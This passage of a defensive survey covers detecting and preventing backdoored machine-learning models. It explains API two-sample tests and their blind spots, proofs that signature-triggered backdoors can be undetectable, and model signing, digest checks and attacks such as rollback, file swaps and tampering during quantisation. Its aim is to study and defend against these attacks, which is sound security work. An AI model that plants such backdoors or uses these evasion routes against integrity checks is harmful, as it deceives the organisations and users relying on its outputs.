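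When the researchers tried to hide the Harry Potter backdoor from this method, its attack success rate fell from 100% to between 13% and 48%. This suggests that evading detection may make a backdoor less effective, but they tried this on only one backdoor. They warn that a clean result does not prove that a model has no backdoor.

### Users who see only an API

Many companies use a language model on someone else's servers through an API, which usually returns only answers. They can't read the model's weights or activations, but they can check whether its answers resemble those of a trusted model. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats this as a two-sample test, a statistical test of whether two sets of observations come from the same source.

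The user sends the same prompts several times to both the API and the trusted model. The test then compares every pair of answers to a prompt and counts the positions at which they have the same token. From these counts it calculates

distance = average similarity within the trusted answers + average similarity within the API's answers − 2 × average similarity between the two sets.

Suppose two answers from the same source agree at 20 of 50 positions on average, while answers from different sources agree at 14. The distance is then 20 + 20 − 2 × 14 = 12. If both sets of answers came from the same model, the distance would be close to zero.

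To judge whether 12 is unusually large, the user can shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and recalculate the distance each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a distance of 12 or more, the test reports a difference. It will also wrongly report a difference in about 5% of comparisons between identical models.

With 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting a difference caused by storing the weights less precisely or adding a hidden watermark to the text. Gao and colleagues used it on 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, and 11 differed from the published weights. Each check cost less than a dollar. These results aren't evidence of tampering, because a provider's model may differ for ordinary reasons, such as an attempt to save money or a mistake in the settings.

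The test can also detect fine-tuning on a subject unrelated to the test passages. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on 1,000 programming examples and tested it on Wikipedia passages. Even after one pass through the examples, the test detected the change more than half the time. It could therefore detect a carelessly fine-tuned substitute even if nobody finds the trigger.

A more careful substitute can pass, because the overall distance is an average over the prompts that the user chose:

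distance = average over prompts x of [distance between the models' answers to x].

If a backdoored model answers all 25 prompts exactly as the original does, all 25 terms are zero apart from sampling noise, and the test raises an alarm only 5% of the time, as it would for the original. The average leaves out answers to prompts containing the trigger, however harmful those answers are. Sending each prompt 1,000 times instead of ten would measure the same 25 terms more precisely, but would still not test the trigger. More varied prompts help a little, but the chance of including a rare trigger remains small, as with standard-input testing.

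Users without the model's weights can collect answers from the API and compare them with later answers. This can reveal a change made after the first collection, but not a backdoor that was already there. The change may also be a legitimate update by the provider.

*DiFR* (2025) describes a newer test, the Rank-based Uniformity Test, which Zhu and colleagues proposed in 2025. The user gets one answer to each prompt from the API and typically 100 from a trusted model on their own computer. The test ranks the API's answer among the others using the trusted model's probabilities. If both models are the same, each rank should come up about equally often over many prompts.

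*DiFR* uses a shared seed, a number that determines the random choices a model makes while writing. This lets the user check particular answers instead of comparing only their overall distribution. A backdoored model can also pass both newer tests if none of the prompts the user checks contains the trigger.

### What each method needs

The table lists one important failure of each method. A "trusted model" may be the approved version, its base or another clean model, depending on the method.

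| Method | Access to the suspect | Trusted model | Model sizes tested | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding unusually large weight changes | Weights | The original | 0.1 to 3.8 billion parameters | Flags harmless fine-tuning |
| Ranking trigger tokens | Weights, without running the model | The base and several clean fine-tunes | Up to 0.5 billion | Discards triggers made of digits |
| Model diffing with the J++-lens | Weights | The base | 4 billion | Can confuse ordinary specialisation with a backdoor |
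| Activation-matched fine-tuning | Weights and activations | A clean, preferably related model | 7 to 9 billion | Misses arbitrary strings without similar prompts |
| Two-sample test | Answers through an API | The original, or earlier answers from it | 7 to 70 billion in the main simulations | Misses triggers absent from the prompts |

Like Microsoft's scanner, most of these methods are no use for the bank's fraud classifier. But the bank can run its stored payments through the suspect model and the trusted copy, and investigate every payment on which they disagree. If the attacker has already used the trigger successfully, the payments containing it should be among these, so the bank wouldn't have to guess the trigger.

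## The proof that some backdoors cannot be found by testing

Every detection method so far has missed some backdoors that a better method might have found. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that some backdoors would escape every method that finishes in a reasonable time, provided that certain cryptographic problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company could keep a secret way to get any application approved, then sell customers advice on small changes to make, such as altering the last digits of the amount they request.

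### Undetectability as a guessing game

Goldwasser and colleagues define "undetectable" by whether an examiner can tell two kinds of model apart. We can picture this as a game in which a referee flips a coin. On heads, the referee trains a model honestly. On tails, the referee trains one with a backdoor and keeps the secret key that produces its triggers. The examiner receives the model, without the key, and guesses which kind it is. The examiner's success is

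advantage = |2 × probability of a correct guess − 1|.

An examiner who guesses at random is right half the time and has an advantage of 0. One who is right 60% of the time has an advantage of 0.2, and one who is always right has an advantage of 1.

A backdoor is undetectable if every efficient examiner has a negligible advantage. "Efficient" and "negligible" are defined in terms of a number n, roughly the length of the secret key. An efficient examiner's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³. A negligible advantage shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² and one over every other fixed power of n. The definition excludes examiners with unlimited time because they could try every key.

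A black-box examiner can only send inputs to the model and read its answers. A white-box examiner also sees the weights and everything else in the model's description, so white-box undetectability is much harder to achieve.

An undetectable backdoor can't noticeably reduce accuracy on clean inputs, because the examiner could then detect it by measuring that accuracy. Its triggers must also be extremely rare among ordinary inputs, so testing on more held-out data doesn't help.

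### Triggers as hard to find as forged signatures

The black-box theorem relies on digital signatures. Someone with a secret key can compute a signature for a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. Without the secret key, nobody can produce a valid signature in a reasonable time, even after seeing many valid ones.

An input triggers the backdoor if it contains a valid signature. On every other input, the backdoored model gives the same answer as the original. The backdoored model can check signatures but doesn't contain the key for making them. Anyone without the key who found an input on which the two models differ would have forged a signature, so finding such an input is infeasible if forgery is.

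At a common security level, forging a signature takes about 2^128 steps. A tester who tried a billion inputs per second would need around 10^22 years to make that many attempts. A cleverer search wouldn't help much either, because any method that found the backdoor faster could also be used to forge signatures faster.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this works for any training procedure, assuming that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and much of modern cryptography depends on them. The inputs must also be long enough to contain a signature, which can take hundreds of bits. An image is easily long enough, but a card payment with a few short fields might not be.

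Without the key, even a tester who has the original model and can read the backdoored model's weights can't efficiently find an input on which the two models differ. But reading the weights may reveal that the model checks signatures, which the researchers didn't try to hide. The theorem's guarantee that the backdoor's existence stays hidden therefore applies only to testers who can't look inside the model.

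If the bank caught one of the attacker's payments, it could block that payment but couldn't use it to work out the next trigger. Microsoft's scanner benefited from backdoors that responded to fragments of their triggers, but this backdoor doesn't respond to a fragment of a signature, or to a valid signature copied onto a different message.

Further training may not remove the backdoor either. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can convert any neural network into one that gives the same answers but doesn't change under gradient descent, the usual method of training. But a defender would probably notice that training had no effect, which should make them suspicious.

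### When the examiner can read the weights

In the white-box theorem, the examiner has the model's weights, architecture, training data and even the random numbers used in training, but still can't tell whether the model has a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues prove this only for two kinds of small network, each with a single hidden layer.

The first kind uses random Fourier features. Its hidden layer has fixed random weights, and training changes only how the model combines that layer's outputs. The proof for this kind assumes that certain problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard even for quantum computers. Cryptographers make similar assumptions when they design encryption to withstand quantum computers.

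The second kind uses ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero and are also common in larger networks. The proof for this kind assumes that it is hard to solve sparse PCA, the problem of detecting a faint pattern that affects only a few unknown coordinates of otherwise random data.

In both cases, the attacker tampers only with the random numbers. A client could therefore receive a backdoored model even with proof that the company had run the right training program on the right data. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client supply the random numbers or require proof that they were generated honestly.

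These white-box backdoors are easier to copy than the signature-based ones, because anyone who has seen one triggered input can produce others. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) credits Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with a more basic objection, that people without the key can efficiently find changes to an input that fool the lattice-based model at least as well as the attacker's trigger does. The key therefore gives the attacker no special power. This doesn't help the examiner, because the same search must work about equally well on an honest model. Otherwise, the examiner could use it to tell the two models apart.

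The proofs left open whether anyone could build such a model with ordinary software. Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built one with standard numerical tools in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*. Their statistical tests found no difference from clean models, though such tests can't confirm the cryptographic assumption the proofs rely on.

### Extensions to larger networks

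Most deployed models have many layers, and their developers train the weights instead of leaving them random. The 2022 white-box theorem therefore doesn't cover ordinary trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Two papers from 2026 extend the idea to deeper networks.

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this result for pre-trained image classifiers, including vision transformers. Across nine combinations of model and dataset, the detectors Neural Cleanse, FeatureRE and UNICORN had an average advantage of only 0.12, equivalent to guessing correctly about 56% of the time. The attack succeeded more than 93% of the time on one standard image collection, but it reduced accuracy on clean inputs by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points. A bank that had recorded the approved model's accuracy would notice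 the larger of these losses.

The proof shows that an efficient examiner's advantage tends towards zero as the layers become wider, but not how small the advantage is for a layer of a particular width.

Bogdanov and colleagues prove a stronger form of undetectability, in which even an examiner with unlimited computing power has only a small advantage in telling a backdoored network from a clean one. The proof covers deep networks, but only if the first layer is a fixed random one that compresses the input, the later layers don't stretch or shrink distances too much, and the inputs are whole numbers from a limited range. The backdoor makes two very different inputs produce almost the same output. This could help someone evade a system that detects differences between inputs, but it doesn't generally let an attacker choose the model's answer.

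| Result | Models covered | What the examiner sees | What the proof assumes is hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, black-box | Any classifier with long enough inputs | Answers | Forging signatures |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, white-box | Two kinds of network with one hidden layer | Weights and training data | Lattice problems or sparse PCA |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Pre-trained image classifiers | Weights | Sparse PCA |
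| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer | Weights | Nothing for hiding the backdoor; lattice problems for keeping outsiders from using it |

The proof also extends to language models, but the extension depends on indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling programs that Bogdanov and colleagues consider far from practical. The honest models in the extension must contain scrambled programs too, so the theorem compares a backdoored model with honest ones that no company would normally train.

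### Backdoors planted through training examples

These theorems prove only that some backdoors are undetectable. Many of the backdoors that researchers planted in the experiments described earlier were easy to detect. Petrowitsch and colleagues accept that no detector can catch every backdoor, but still compare detectors on particular classes of backdoor.

Backdoors that a model learns from poisoned examples may be unable to use this kind of cryptographic protection. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers the case where the attacker's secret rule affects training only through the examples' labels. If training can teach the attacker's model which inputs are triggers, the same training can teach a defender's model. The defender needs the suspect model's weights and as many labelled examples, with and without the trigger, as the attacker used. Choosing a rule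 that is too hard to learn from examples wouldn't help the attacker, because the attacker's model couldn't learn it either.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two rules that each depended on a secret key. With the easier rule, the attack success rate and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together. With the cryptographically hard rule, both stayed at chance.

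Kaneko's result is reassuring about data poisoners, but much less so about someone with write access to a registry. It excludes attackers who tamper with the weights or the randomness of training, which are the methods the theorems above rely on. It also concerns reconstructing the rule from known triggers, which defenders rarely have before an attack, and doesn't guarantee that they can detect a backdoor.

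### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender who can't tell whether a model has a backdoor may still be able to make the model harmless. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

The simplest approach, which the 2022 paper had already analysed, is to add random noise to an input several times and average the model's answers. This neutralises triggers that change the input by much less than the noise does. An attacker who knows the amount of noise can use a bigger change, or make the model give wrong answers to every nearby input. More noise also makes the answers to ordinary inputs less accurate.

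The 2024 method instead asks the model about inputs that may be far from the suspicious one. Suppose the correct output is a risk score that follows a straight-line rule. The defender wants the score for an input x but doesn't trust the model's answer of 90. The defender picks two random inputs that lie on a straight line with x, at distances of 4 and 6 from it. If the model scores them 30 and 40, the score rises by 5 per unit of distance, so the score at x should be

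30 − 4 × 5 = 10.

The defender repeats this with other pairs and takes the median. The attacker can't defeat this method by corrupting the answers near x, because each point in a pair, considered alone, is distributed like an ordinary input. To spoil most of the estimates, the attacker would have to corrupt many ordinary answers, which would noticeably lower the model's accuracy.

The drawback is that small errors in the model's scores become larger errors in the estimate. If the model had scored the two inputs in the example 31 and 39, the estimate would be 15 instead of 10. In the basic version of the theorem, the model's answers to most inputs must be 20n times as accurate as the result the defender wants, where n is the number of input variables. With 50 variables, a result accurate to within 10 points requires most of the model's answers to be accurate to within 0.01 points.

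Another version produces a whole clean model. It works when the correct answers depend mainly on a limited set of simple patterns, as in a shallow decision tree. The defender uses the suspect model only to find out which patterns matter, then measures their strength on fresh labelled data. The new model is essentially the same whether or not the suspect model had a backdoor.

Goldwasser and colleagues make no assumption about how the attacker built the model, and the defender can check its accuracy directly. But the proofs require the correct answers to be close to a known type of rule and the ordinary inputs to have a known distribution, usually a uniform one. Fraud doesn't follow a linear rule, and card payments aren't spread evenly over all possible values, so the bank can't apply these theorems to its classifier. The bank could also train a new classifier on its own data, so removing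 a backdoor is only worthwhile if it takes fewer resources than retraining. The researchers describe their results as preliminary evidence that the approach could work for real models.

### Why the theorems leave file comparison intact

In the guessing game, the examiner has to tell a backdoored model from an honest one that the same training procedure could have produced. Honest training is partly random, so two honest runs give different weights. The examiner has no record of which weights to expect, so they cannot conclude from unfamiliar weights that a model is backdoored.

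A bank with a trusted copy can check whether a file is the exact one it approved, which is easier than finding a backdoor. The substitute gives different answers to triggered inputs, so it can't be the same file. Its digest will differ too, unless the attacker finds a second file with the same digest, which cryptographic hash functions are designed to prevent. None of the theorems shows how to find such a file. They assume that cryptography is strong, which would also make the bank's digest comparison reliable.

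In the game in Choudhary and colleagues' paper, the examiner has to tell backdoored models from honest ones, which are copies of the original classifier with a little random noise added to the weights. The original itself is not among the models being examined. A defender who had the original file would find that both kinds of model differed from it, and could reject both without knowing which was malicious.

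Comparing the two models' answers is a weaker test than comparing their files. By the black-box theorem, the bank could run its trusted copy and the substitute on payments it made up and never find a difference in their answers. It could find one only by running both models on stored payments in which the attacker had already used the trigger.

The theorems matter most when there is no approved file to compare the model with, as with a newly retrained model or one from an unknown developer. A signature on the files can then help establish who trained and approved the model.

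## Signing models and checking them before loading

Comparing digests protects the bank only if its servers can get the approved digest from somewhere the attacker can't write to. Model signing helps by attaching a cryptographic signature to a model's digests, so others can check who approved those exact files. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released version 1.0 of a signing tool in April 2025. In June it published the tool's signature format as a specification, OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), which other software can use.

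### From a folder of files to one signature

The bank's fraud classifier might consist of a weight file, a configuration file and a script that prepares payments for the model. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) explain in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* how one signature can cover all three. The tool first hashes each file. It then writes a manifest, a list that pairs each file's path with its digest:

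M = [(path 1, H(file 1)), (path 2, H(file 2)), …]

Here H is the hash function. Finally, the tool signs the manifest with a secret key:

s = Sign(secret key, M).

It saves M and s in a separate file, together with the information a verifier needs. It doesn't change the model's files, so it works for any model format.

Before loading the model, a server uses the matching public key to check that s is a valid signature of the manifest M. It then hashes the files it has received and compares the digests with those in the manifest. If an attacker changes a file, its digest no longer matches the manifest, and if the attacker also updates the manifest, the signature is no longer valid.

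The server must also check who signed the model, because an attacker can sign a backdoored model with their own key and produce a valid signature. The tool therefore requires the expected signer's identity when it verifies a Sigstore signature. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry alliance Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends checking the signer against company policy before checking the files.

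Signing each file separately would be weaker than signing them together. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) points out that people could then mix files from different releases. For example, an attacker could combine the bank's newest weights with last year's configuration, and both files would have valid signatures. Red Hat also signed an IBM language model and then deleted its configuration file, and verification failed even though the weights were intact.

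A signature protects only the files listed in its manifest. According to *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, publishers often sign the weights but leave out templates and configuration, which people expect to edit after release. Signing the whole release and checking it when the model runs would have prevented the attack in that paper. A verifier should also reject files that aren't in the manifest, because otherwise an attacker could add a new script without changing the signed files.

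### What Sigstore's public log adds

A company that signs with a long-lived key has to guard it for years, because anyone who stole it could sign anything. Sigstore, the open-source signing service the tool uses by default, avoids this problem. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes how a training job proves its identity through a login service and receives a certificate valid just long enough to sign one model. Sigstore then records the signature and certificate in a public log.

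The log entry lets people verify the signature after the certificate has expired. The log also lets the bank see every signature made in its name. If the bank's training job has produced twelve models this year but the log contains thirteen signatures under the job's identity, an insider or an intruder must have used that identity once. The bank can then find the extra entry and block the model.

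The log doesn't prevent the thirteenth signature, though. Someone has to notice it by comparing the log with the bank's own records, and a server may load the model before then. A bank that doesn't want to publish its signing activity can run a private Sigstore installation or use ordinary keys, both of which OMS supports, but fewer outsiders will then be watching for misuse.

### Four substitutions of the fraud classifier

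Suppose the bank has approved version 7 of its classifier, whose manifest digest begins with 3f9a. Its servers accept only models signed by the training job. The bank also keeps a deployment record outside the registry that lists the digest each service should load. The attacker can write to the registry but can't edit the record.

The attacker first overwrites the weights of version 7. The new file doesn't match the manifest, so the server refuses to load it. The server must also refuse if the signature is missing, because someone who can overwrite the weights can probably delete the signature stored beside them. Kliukovkin proposes a design for KServe that blocks startup after any verification error, including a crash of the verifier. An attacker can then stop new servers from starting by damaging a file, but Kliukovkin accepts this as better than loading an unverified model. The bank can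 recover by restoring its trusted copy.

Next, the attacker leaves the files alone and moves the "production" label to version 4, which the training job signed a year ago. The signature is valid and from the right signer, so a signature check passes. Security engineers call this a rollback attack. It can do harm without a backdoor, because version 4 may miss a type of fraud that the bank has since learned to catch. The attacker could also point the label at a different model with the same signer, such as one that predicts late payments. The deployment record stops both attempts because neither model's digest begins with 3f9a. However, the bank can no longer release a model just by moving a label, because every release requires a change to the record, even a deliberate return to version 4.

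In the third case, the attacker plants the backdoor before the bank signs the model, so the signature, signer and digest are all correct and checking them doesn't reveal the backdoor. Google (2025) argues that signing lets users trust a model, provided that nobody has compromised the training infrastructure.

Nesbitt (2026), in *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries*, describes a similar attack on ordinary software, the December 2024 compromise of the computer-vision package Ultralytics. The project's own release process published the first malicious releases with valid attestations (signed statements about a file's origin). Attackers uploaded a later batch with a leaked token, and those files had no attestations. The missing attestations helped investigators separate the two groups, but a user who required a valid attestation would still have accepted the first releases.

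An attacker who can write to the registry may be able to get a backdoored model signed without touching the training machine. If the bank uploads a finished model to the registry and a separate job fetches it for signing, the attacker can replace the model before the job fetches it. CoSAI recommends signing as early as possible for this reason. The bank's training job should compute the digests and sign before it uploads anything.

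In the last case, the server verifies version 7, and the attacker changes the file before the model software reads it. Someone with access only to the registry can do this if the server downloads the model once to check it and again to load it. If the server loads the copy it checked, the attacker needs access to the server's own storage. Kliukovkin warns that another program sharing that storage could alter a verified file. In KServe, restarting only the main program also reuses the downloaded file without checking it again.

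*Sentry* hashes the weights after they reach GPU memory, so it checks the same bytes the model uses. Hashing GPT2-XL, a model with about 1.6 billion parameters, could take 26 seconds on a CPU. *Sentry* authenticated models up to 269 times faster than a CPU-based baseline. It still assumes that the verification software is secure.

The table shows which checks stop each substitution. Each column adds a check to those on its left.

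| Substitution | Signature from the expected signer | Exact digest in the deployment record | Check of the bytes in memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights overwritten | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
| Label moved to an older signed model | Passes | Stopped | Stopped |
| Model backdoored before signing | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| File swapped between check and loading | Passes | Passes | Stopped |

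In this case, checking the exact digest stops everything that checking the signature would stop, so a bank that can run only one check at loading should check the digest. The signature is still useful because it shows the person who writes the record that the digest came from the training job.

The digest check also adds little time if the server hashes the model during the download. Kliukovkin found that this added less than 0.1% to the time for a 140 GB model, while reading the file again after the download added 53%. The file could still be swapped between the download and loading, so the storage has to be closed to other programs.

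### Who holds the key and the approval record

These results change if an attacker who can write to the registry can also sign models or edit the record. An approval tag inside the registry doesn't help, because the attacker can edit it along with the model. A signature that the registry adds to every upload doesn't help either. Nesbitt points out that a package registry gives a release uploaded with a stolen token the same signature as a genuine one. That signature protects the file from later changes but doesn't show that the right person uploaded it.

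The bank can divide the work as follows:

| Who | Registry | Signing | Deployment record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training job | Adds versions | Signs its own models | No access |
| Reviewer | Reads | Cannot sign | Enters approved digests |
| Registry administrator | Full control | Cannot sign | No access |
| Server | Reads | Cannot sign | Reads |

An attacker who takes over the registry administrator's account can now damage or delete models, but can't make a server load a substitute. An attacker with the reviewer's account can approve an old signed model but not a new backdoored one. An attacker with the training job's identity can sign a backdoored model but needs the reviewer to approve it.

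The review is a weak last barrier if the reviewer only runs the standard tests. The reviewer should also confirm that the digest belongs to a training run the bank had planned, and that nobody else used the job's identity. If the bank uses a long-lived key, it can keep the key in a hardware device, which the signing tool supports according to *model-signing 1.1.1*. An intruder might still use the device to sign something, but would find it much harder to copy the key.

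The servers' list of accepted signers needs the same protection. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* tells customers to download the company's public certificate from NGC, NVIDIA's model catalogue. An attacker who controlled the whole catalogue service might replace the model, signature and certificate together. Customers would be safer if they obtained the certificate once, confirmed it through another channel and kept their own copy.

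### Converted and quantised models

Teams often change a model's files for good reasons after training. They may convert the model to another format, or quantise it, which means storing its weights with fewer bits to save memory. Either step produces new files with new digests, so the original signature no longer applies. CoSAI therefore recommends a new signature for every derived model.

*What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) points out that a signature on a quantised file shows who produced the file, but not that it is a faithful version of the approved model. Someone who quantises a model can plant a backdoor while doing so and sign the result. To rule that out, a checker has to repeat the quantisation from the approved weights and get exactly the same file.

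Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the 200 most downloaded repositories of GGUF models on Hugging Face in August 2026. None recorded everything a checker would need, and all omitted the build environment, meaning the compiler, the type of processor and the arithmetic settings of the quantisation software. These details matter because a computer can round once or twice when it calculates a × b + c. The tiny difference in the result sometimes makes the software choose another scale for a block of weights, which changes the stored bytes.

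The 198 models may still be reproducible. Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce eight files from four repositories, all by one publisher. The information on the model cards was enough for only one file. After they supplied the arithmetic setting and the exact format of each group of weights, seven of the eight matched on a standard x86 processor. They also found a compiler setting that made different machines produce the same files in their main tests, with no measurable loss of quality.

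The match would have to be exact. In one set of tests, random tampering with up to about 0.2% of the weights could go undetected among the normal differences between machines, and a statistical test failed to detect a targeted edit.

The bank can check a converted model more easily than a stranger can check a public file, because the bank can record its own settings. Its conversion job can take the approved digest as input, check it, and sign a statement that lists the input, the settings and the digest of the output. The bank should also keep any calibration data quantisation uses. When Liu and Tsai recomputed this data for one model, 141 of the 335 groups of weights came out differently. A second machine can then repeat the conversion and compare digests before the reviewer enters the new digest in the deployment record.

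An exact match doesn't prove that a model is safe, because somebody could have designed it to misbehave after being quantised without tampering. The bank should test both the original model and the quantised version it will run.

### Signed models and checked signatures

Among the large model hubs, NVIDIA's NGC has gone furthest in signing. NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes there since March 2025, and the catalogue marks these models with a badge showing that a signature exists. To verify the signature, a customer has to install the signing tool, download the model, signature and certificate, and run a command. NVIDIA doesn't report how many customers do this. In July 2026, Kliukovkin described enforcement by serving platforms as "manual".

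OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a Kaggle prototype that automatically signs each model during upload under the uploader's Kaggle identity, then verifies the signature and displays the result. This should produce many more signatures than asking authors to sign. But someone who stole an author's account would also get a valid signature, and users who rely on the displayed result are trusting Kaggle to have checked it. OpenSSF says it has integrated OMS into Kaggle but also calls the work an experiment, so the case study isn't evidence that Kaggle signs all its models.

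Hugging Face is further behind. Publishers can put a signature file beside a model there, but in April 2025 Red Hat listed integration with the hub among its hopes. A year later, Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) reported that many open repositories offered limited cryptographic assurance about where a model came from or whether it had been changed. *Conjunctive Poisoning* found that publishers on open hubs rarely sign whole releases. A company that requires signatures would therefore have to reject many of the models there, or inspect them and sign its own copies.

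Red Hat distributes a tool for Kubernetes that automatically verifies a model's signature before a program starts, if an administrator has marked that program for checking. According to Kliukovkin, this tool can't require a specific digest, so it doesn't stop a rollback to another model from an accepted signer. His design for KServe checks both the signature and the digest, but KServe's developers were still reviewing it in July 2026.

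CoSAI describes three maturity levels for organisations that adopt signing. At the first level, a signature connects a model to its creator and reveals later changes. At the second, signed records also link the model to its sources, such as a base model, which would cover the bank's conversion job. At the third, the signed records include details of how the organisation trained and tested the model, and software uses them to enforce company policy. The bank could then reject any model without a signed test result. But a signed statement that the classifier has 98.1% clean accuracy would be true of the backdoored version too. The third level also doesn't guarantee protection from rollback unless the policy names the version that should run.

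Government rules are less specific about signatures. Help Net Security points to the European Union's AI Act, which requires documentation of training data and methods and risk assessments for high-risk systems. It also cites NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which treats components from outside suppliers as a risk that organisations need to manage. Both give a company a reason to keep records of a model's origin, but they don't replace a check at loading. A company could document version 7 thoroughly and still let its servers load whatever file appeared under that name.

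### Provenance and scanning

Supporters of signing argue that organisations should establish a model's provenance, meaning where it came from and who changed it, before judging its behaviour. In *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) point out that nothing on the open hubs shows whether an uploaded model matches the one its developers trained. If the files might have changed since then, the developers' own tests are weak evidence of how they behave. *Position* proposes using Sigstore to let publishers prove facts about their training datasets as well.

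This argument is very strong for a model substituted in the bank's registry, because comparing digests avoids the scanners' false alarms and works even when nobody could find the backdoor by testing.

But a valid signature shows that a model is sound only if the signer knew it was. *Signing is for the bad days* (Nesbitt, 2026) notes that a recorded digest can't show whether the bytes were ever the right ones, and presents signing as the answer. However, Mir2k could have signed its malicious GGUF files, and every check would have confirmed that they came from Mir2k. An insider with access to a company's training jobs could likewise get a sabotaged model signed. Sharif's draft proposal for an internet standard adds that signing model files doesn't cover the training data's origin or the answers a deployed model gives.

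Scanning is therefore most useful before approval, when it may catch something that a trusted supplier missed. The result applies only to the bytes scanned. If the bank signs the scan report together with the model's digest, a server can later confirm that it is loading the file the bank scanned. Without that link, a registry writer could replace the model as soon as the scan finished.
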